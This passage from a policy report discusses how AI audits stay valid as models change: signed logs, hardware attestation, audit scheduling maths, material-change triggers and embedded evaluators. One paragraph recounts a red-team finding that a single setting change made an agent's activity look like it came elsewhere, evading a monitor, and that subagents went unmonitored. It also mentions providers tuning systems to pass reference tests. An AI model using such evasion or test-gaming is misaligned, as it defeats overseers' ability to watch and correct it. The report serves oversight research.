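A signed log could link the audited system to the one being served. For each answer, the provider would record the hashes of the weights, system prompt and filters, and add a digital signature. The signature shows who wrote the record and reveals any later alteration, so the provider could not quietly rewrite the log after an incident. The provider could still write a false entry, because the signature does not verify that the recorded hashes are those of the system that produced the answer.

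The AI chips could keep the records themselves, which would reduce this reliance on the provider's word. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers this as one way for countries to check each other's compliance with a treaty. It concludes that the approach could eventually give the clearest view of how chips are used, but that it poses unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as chip suppliers that one side does not trust. Some existing chips might need replacing.

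### Hardware attestation

Some recent chips can already attest to the software they run. They have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's operator should not be able to read or alter. The chip measures the software loaded there and signs the result, which a customer can compare with the measurement published for the audited system.

Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a model by running a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With a single user, the speed fell from 117 to 99 tokens a second (15 per cent). With 64 simultaneous requests, the slowdown was only about 3 per cent, a figure more relevant to a popular service. The test does not show how much the protection would slow a leading model spread over many chips.

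The larger obstacles are practical. Providers have to install suitable hardware and agree to offer attestation. Customers need a trustworthy measurement to compare against, so somebody has to inspect the software, and Cai and colleagues think that parts of it would have to be open source. Customers must also trust the chip's manufacturer. If the protected area contains only the model, attestation does not cover the filters and routing outside it.

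Cryptographers have tried to avoid relying on special hardware by using mathematical proofs that a given model produced a given answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one such proof takes several minutes to generate for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too long for a chatbot. Other methods need less computation, but they also require the provider's cooperation.

In the EU, the Commission's evaluators could use their powers of access to calculate the hashes of the weights, prompts and filters themselves, without waiting for providers to volunteer. They could do this at the start of an audit, then return unannounced and calculate the hashes again.

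## When a change calls for a new audit

Once an auditor knows that a system has changed, somebody has to decide whether people can still rely on the old result. Facchini examined this in a November 2026 preprint, the study of start-up funding in which only one of four audited models lasted a year. Language models made 248,400 funding decisions in three rounds, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

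Google and Mistral retired their models before the second round, and the hosting company Together AI withdrew DeepSeek's from the service that Facchini had used. These withdrawals took place between 14 May and 1 June 2026, less than nine months after the audit, so a one-year certificate would still have been in force. OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same dated name. In 2025 that model gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders on average, and a year later about €13,000 more.

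That fall is statistically significant if the test treats every decision as a separate observation, but not if it allows for the study having used only 36 founder names. The evidence that the model's behaviour changed overall is stronger. Facchini measured nine effects, including those of gender and ethnic origin, and differences as large as those between the two years would arise only about once in 200 tries if nothing had changed. A repeat five weeks after the second round found almost the same preference for elite founders, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the fall, although a single repeat can't rule it out.

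### Why the bias lasted and the evidence did not

Every model favoured elite founders in all 16 runs that used the original business plan, and so did the successors of the retired models. Facchini argues that developers train their models on similar data, which reflect investors' past preference for elite graduates. The bias is therefore common to a whole class of models, even though each audit result covers only one model on one date.

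A model's successor can show the same bias in a different form. In 2025, DeepSeek's model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders about 33 points more often, but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who retested only the amounts would have reported a large improvement and missed the wider gap in funding rates.

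Facchini suggests that auditors could test a property across a provider's successive models, or that regulators could make providers keep fixed versions stable, announce changes and state in each answer which model produced it. Testing successive models works for a bias the models share, but it can't rule out that the newest model has an ability its predecessors lacked.

An audit result probably stays valid for longer if it found a dangerous ability than if it found none. If a model can help somebody make a pathogen, a more capable successor probably can too, unless the developer has deliberately removed the ability. But a successor might have the ability even if an audit of the earlier model didn't find it.

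Providers' own announcements are a weak basis for timing new audits. Facchini read the published policies and contracts of the five developers in the study and of Together AI. The stated notice before a model's withdrawal ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral had policies of giving six months' notice but gave three for the models in the study. Google began redirecting requests for one of its audited models to a newer one on 8 October 2026, 24 days after the second round, and recorded the change only in its public notes.

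### How quickly a schedule becomes stale

Suppose a provider updates a system at random moments, at an average rate of λ updates a year, and an auditor tests it every τ years. The chance that no update has arrived by time t after an audit is e^(−λt). Averaging this from one audit to the next gives the share of the time that the audited version is in service:

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ).

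With monthly updates, λ is 12. For a yearly audit, the share is (1 − e^(−12)) / 12, or about 8 per cent. For a quarterly audit, λτ is 3 and the share is about 32 per cent.

The auditor could instead start an audit at every update. If each audit takes time d, the current version has a finished audit only if it has been in service for at least d, which has probability e^(−λd). For three-week audits and monthly updates, this is e^(−0.69), or about 50 per cent.

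The formula for scheduled audits assumes that they take no time. If they also take three weeks, the version tested at the start must still be current when the report is ready, which halves the shares for scheduled audits.

| Schedule, with monthly updates on average | Audits a year | Share of time covered if audits are instant | Share if each audit takes three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 8% | 4% |
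| Quarterly | 4 | 32% | 16% |
| Monthly | 12 | 63% | 32% |
| After every update | 12 on average | 100% | 50% |

Starting audits when the provider releases an update gives better coverage than starting the same number on a monthly schedule, because no audit begins on a version that is already several weeks old. But 12 audits a year would cost $3.6 million even at the lowest estimate by Brundage and colleagues, and about half would finish after the provider had replaced the version being tested.

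These figures depend on updates arriving independently and at a steady average rate, whereas real providers may bunch them around a launch or release them on fixed dates. If updates came exactly a month apart, a three-week audit after each one would cover the current version only 31 per cent of the time, because no version would last longer than a month. The figures also depend on the provider never returning to an earlier version. For audits that start at updates, the provider must tell the auditor immediately, and the auditor must have enough staff to start one audit before finishing another.

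The least realistic assumption is that every update invalidates the previous audit result. If only one update in ten did, and the auditor could tell which, the result of a yearly audit that took no time to complete would be valid 58 per cent of the time instead of 8. A regulator with a good definition of material change could therefore get much more from the same number of audits.

### What counts as a material change

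Abraham and Bucknall argue that existing rules use terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification" but rarely specify how much a system's behaviour must change to qualify. They propose three triggers, each with a different consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores or refusals change by more than a set amount, or a dangerous ability appears for the first time | Evaluate the model fully again |
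| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing, a tool or the computing budget | Record the change and disclose it within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because a provider knows when it has edited a filter. The capability trigger matters most for safety, but somebody has to test the updated system to know whether it applies. A regulator would therefore need a cheap test to run after every disclosed change, to decide which changes need a full audit.

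Abraham and Bucknall leave the choice of thresholds to others. They warn that a provider could tune its system to behave well on the reference prompts while its behavior changed elsewhere. They suggest rotating the tests or giving some private ones to qualified outsiders.

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models measure a change by computing power rather than behaviour. Under the July 2025 version, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold is easy to check but a poor guide to risk, since fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that power. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and does not address many changes to the system around the model.

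The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to what an auditor needs. A provider that signs it must update its safety report on a model if it has reason to think a change has seriously weakened its argument that the risks are acceptable. The change might be further training, a new tool or a serious incident. For its most capable models, the provider must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code therefore covers changes that don't alter the weights, but the provider itself judges how much a change has weakened its argument.

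Developers' policies mostly tie new tests to new models. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies they studied document substantial re-evaluation for major releases, but each company decides which releases are major. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 was unusually specific, calling for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which takes account of better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

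### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI get some changes approved in advance. In a "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they pose. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application, provided they pass the tests in the plan. A plan might let the manufacturer retrain a program that detects tumours in X-rays on new images every quarter, as long as it misses no more tumours than before on a fixed set of scans. Using the program to detect another disease would need a new application.

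An AI auditor could approve routine changes to a chatbot in the same way. The plan might allow the provider to reword the system prompt if the chatbot still refused a private set of dangerous requests. This arrangement would let the provider work quickly and save the auditor's time for unexpected changes.

Approving changes in advance works less well for a new general-purpose model. The maker of the X-ray program can say what an update should improve and what could go wrong, but a chatbot's developer may not know what a new model can do until people have used it for months. Like any list of tests, a plan that approved new models in advance would cover only the capabilities its writers had thought of.

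The next table applies these approaches to two of the changes in the imaginary chatbot from the start of the report.

| Approach | Looser filter in March | New model in June |
|---|---|---|
| The three triggers | Disclosure, and a full evaluation if refusals change enough | A full evaluation if abilities or refusals change enough |
| EU guidelines' threshold | Does not apply | Applies only if another company heavily modified an existing model |
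| EU Code of Practice | A new report if the change seriously weakens the safety argument | A safety report on the new model |
| A plan in the style of the FDA's | Allowed if the plan covers it and the chatbot passes the tests | Probably a new application |

### Small changes that add up

Small updates can add up unnoticed if the auditor compares each version only with the one before. Suppose an auditor must return if an update raises the share of risky questions that a chatbot answers by more than 1 percentage point. If 12 monthly updates each raise it by half a point, the share rises by 6 points without triggering a new audit. In general, n changes that each stay within a limit δ can move the system by as much as nδ.

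The auditor can avoid this by comparing every version with the last one that passed a full audit. In the example, the third update would bring the total rise to 1.5 points and trigger a new audit. The auditor should reset the baseline only after that audit, or the same gradual rise could begin again.

Changes to different parts of a system can also combine. Suppose the audited chatbot's filter blocks 90 per cent of risky questions and the model refuses 90 per cent of those that get through. The chatbot then answers 1 in 100 risky questions (0.1 × 0.1), which is below the auditor's limit of 3 in 100.

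| Filter | Model | Risky questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original, blocks 90% | Original, refuses 90% | 1 in 100 |
| Looser, blocks 80% | Original, refuses 90% | 2 in 100 |
| Original, blocks 90% | New, refuses 80% | 2 in 100 |
| Looser, blocks 80% | New, refuses 80% | 4 in 100 |

A tester who tried each change separately on the original system would pass both, but the chatbot with both changes would exceed the limit. The figures assume that the model is equally likely to refuse any question that reaches it. If the filter and the model tend to miss the same questions, the result would be worse.

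A fixed baseline is useful only while somebody can still run it. According to Facchini, Anthropic promises in its documentation to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists. The auditor needs the old prompt, filters and settings as well as the weights, so an audit contract should require the provider to keep the whole tested system until the next full audit.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

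Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated audits that use a fixed baseline. They studied programs that sort people into two categories, called classifiers, rather than language models. In each of ten periods, an auditor ran the updated classifier and the frozen original on the same new cases. This showed whether updating had widened or narrowed the gap between two groups of people in how often the classifier correctly identified positive cases.

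The auditor calculated a 95 per cent interval for the change in the gap. The verdict was an increase if the whole interval lay above half a percentage point, a reduction if it all lay below minus half a point, and hardly any change if it lay entirely between those limits. Any other interval was inconclusive.

Ceross and Zhu compared two common ways of calculating the interval in one set of 2,000 simulated audits, each with 1,250 cases per period. The two methods produced intervals of the same width from the same data, but placed them differently around the estimate.

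| Method | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Inconclusive | Wrong share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile interval | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 4% |
| Basic interval | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10% |

An auditor who used the basic interval would reach a verdict about five times as often, but a larger share of those verdicts would be wrong. Thirteen of the 43 wrong verdicts were findings of a reduction that had not happened or was too small to count. Neither method was consistently better across the other settings tested.

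Even with 12,500 cases over the ten periods, most audits were inconclusive. An auditor who promises to check every small update for a change of half a point should therefore expect many inconclusive results. The auditor should fix the method and the margin in advance, because a provider that could choose the method after seeing the data might pick one that gave a reassuring result.

Averaging over more periods does not necessarily correct the estimate. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the original classifier treats both groups alike and the updated one has a gap of 5 points. In a finite sample, chance differences make the original appear to have a gap of about 2 points on average, because the size of a gap can't be negative. The audit therefore reports an average increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten such periods makes the estimates cluster more tightly around 3.

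The gap between groups can also shrink because the classifier has become worse for the group it used to work better for. Ceross and Zhu therefore recommend reporting each group's results as well as the difference between them.

### Repeating only part of an audit

A full audit after every material change would be slow and expensive, so the auditor could repeat only the tests whose results the change might affect. The next table shows a possible approach for a chatbot.

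| Change | What to test again | What probably still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A looser filter | Requests that the filter should block, sent to the whole system | What the model can do with its filters off |
| A rewritten system prompt | Refusals, and behaviour over long conversations | What the model can do without the prompt |
| A new tool | Any ability that the tool might strengthen | Findings about the model without tools |
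| A new model | Everything that depends on the model | Findings about the company's staff and procedures |

This is easier if the first audit tested the parts separately as well as together, for example by testing the model both with and without its filters.

Partial re-testing can go wrong when people combine results from different versions. Reynolds argues that two findings can each be well supported without supporting a conclusion that combines them. He is writing about the steps from a benchmark score to a claim about practical use, but the same problem arises here. A test of the new filter in March and a test of the new model in June don't show how the two work together. The auditor should run at least a small set of tests on the complete current system after each material change. Some of these should be chosen at random from the tests that the change supposedly can't affect, because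 the auditor may have misjudged what the change affects.

### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues call for "live certification" so that findings lapse when their conditions change. The auditor keeps an up-to-date record of those conditions and, after a material change, flags or downgrades the certificate until a review is complete. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. An AI developer may change its product far more often than an airline changes its organisation, so its certificate could be under review for much of the year.

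A certificate that lapses too easily could also discourage repairs. If a provider discovers that its chatbot is giving out dangerous instructions, it should tighten the filter that day without worrying about losing its certificate. A regulator could let urgent safety fixes go ahead at once, mark the certificate as provisional and require a partial re-test within a few weeks. Customers would need to see the certificate's current status, because a copy printed in a sales brochure won't show that the auditor has suspended it.

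Continuous auditing would shorten the delay. Automated tests could run every day and alert the auditor when a result moves outside its agreed range, much like the outside checks for undisclosed changes. Companies that build products on another company's model can do some of this monitoring themselves. Facchini advises them to use a fixed version of the model, record which model answered each request, and treat a redirect or a notice of withdrawal as a reason for a new audit. They should also keep the exact test prompts and scoring rules so they can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

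Daily tests would probably detect if a chatbot became more willing to discuss nerve agents, but not if it acquired an ability that none of them covers. The auditor still needs time to explore the new version for such abilities.

### Evaluators inside the company

The fullest version of continuous auditing would place auditors inside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving independent evaluators access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of its own employees. The paper, written mostly by staff of GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, focuses on risks from a company's own use of AI, such as agents that write its code and help train its next models.

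Internal systems keep changing, which is one reason for evaluators to work on site. A developer could build a copy for remote evaluators, but it would have to update the copy whenever it gave its agents new tools or permissions, and the evaluators would struggle to check that the copy was accurate.

METR conducted the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity appear to come from another source, so the monitor was much less likely to examine it. Because of a bug, the system also wasn't monitoring subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. METR described the first flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence for inside access, but it comes from one person examining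 part of one system.

Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to be continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. Evaluators would examine how a company monitors its agents, what the agents can access, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive passages on much the same terms as Amodei proposed, and the evaluators would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. If that failed, the evaluators could eventually take particularly serious concerns to a government body.

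By 21 September 2026, when GovAI published the paper, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to host embedded evaluators. Amodei had committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman had then promised independent evaluators access similar to that of OpenAI's employees. These promises were public statements, and METR's earlier work at the two companies had been short and narrow.

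Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff do, which is the "cultural capture" that Edwards fears. Charnock and colleagues recommend agreeing the terms of independence in advance. They also propose a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor, mainly to protect the developer's secrets. They mention that certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar rule would stop AI evaluators from hoping for a job at the company they are assessing, but it would also make it harder to recruit from an already small pool of experts.

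Being paid by the developer also threatens an evaluator's independence, as it would any auditor's. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors may fear losing access after an unfavourable report. That fear could affect unpaid evaluators too, and a continuous arrangement would give the company many chances to withdraw access. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit. One such model, the central fund in the Gujarat experiment, worked for short factory visits, but nobody has tried it for evaluators who stay inside an AI company.

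One of the safeguards Charnock and colleagues suggest for developers is a contract that could let them withdraw before the evaluators publish their findings. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would weaken the assessments considerably because the company could suppress the worst reports. If a contract includes such a clause, it should at least require the evaluators to announce the withdrawal.

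Voluntary assessments also put the companies that agree to them at a disadvantage. Evaluators may find something embarrassing or illegal, and a court could order disclosure of their records, as when a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that well-intentioned developers would bear these risks, while companies that refused to take part would avoid them. A law requiring every large developer to admit evaluators would remove this disadvantage, and it could also prevent a company from ending the arrangement after an unfavourable report.
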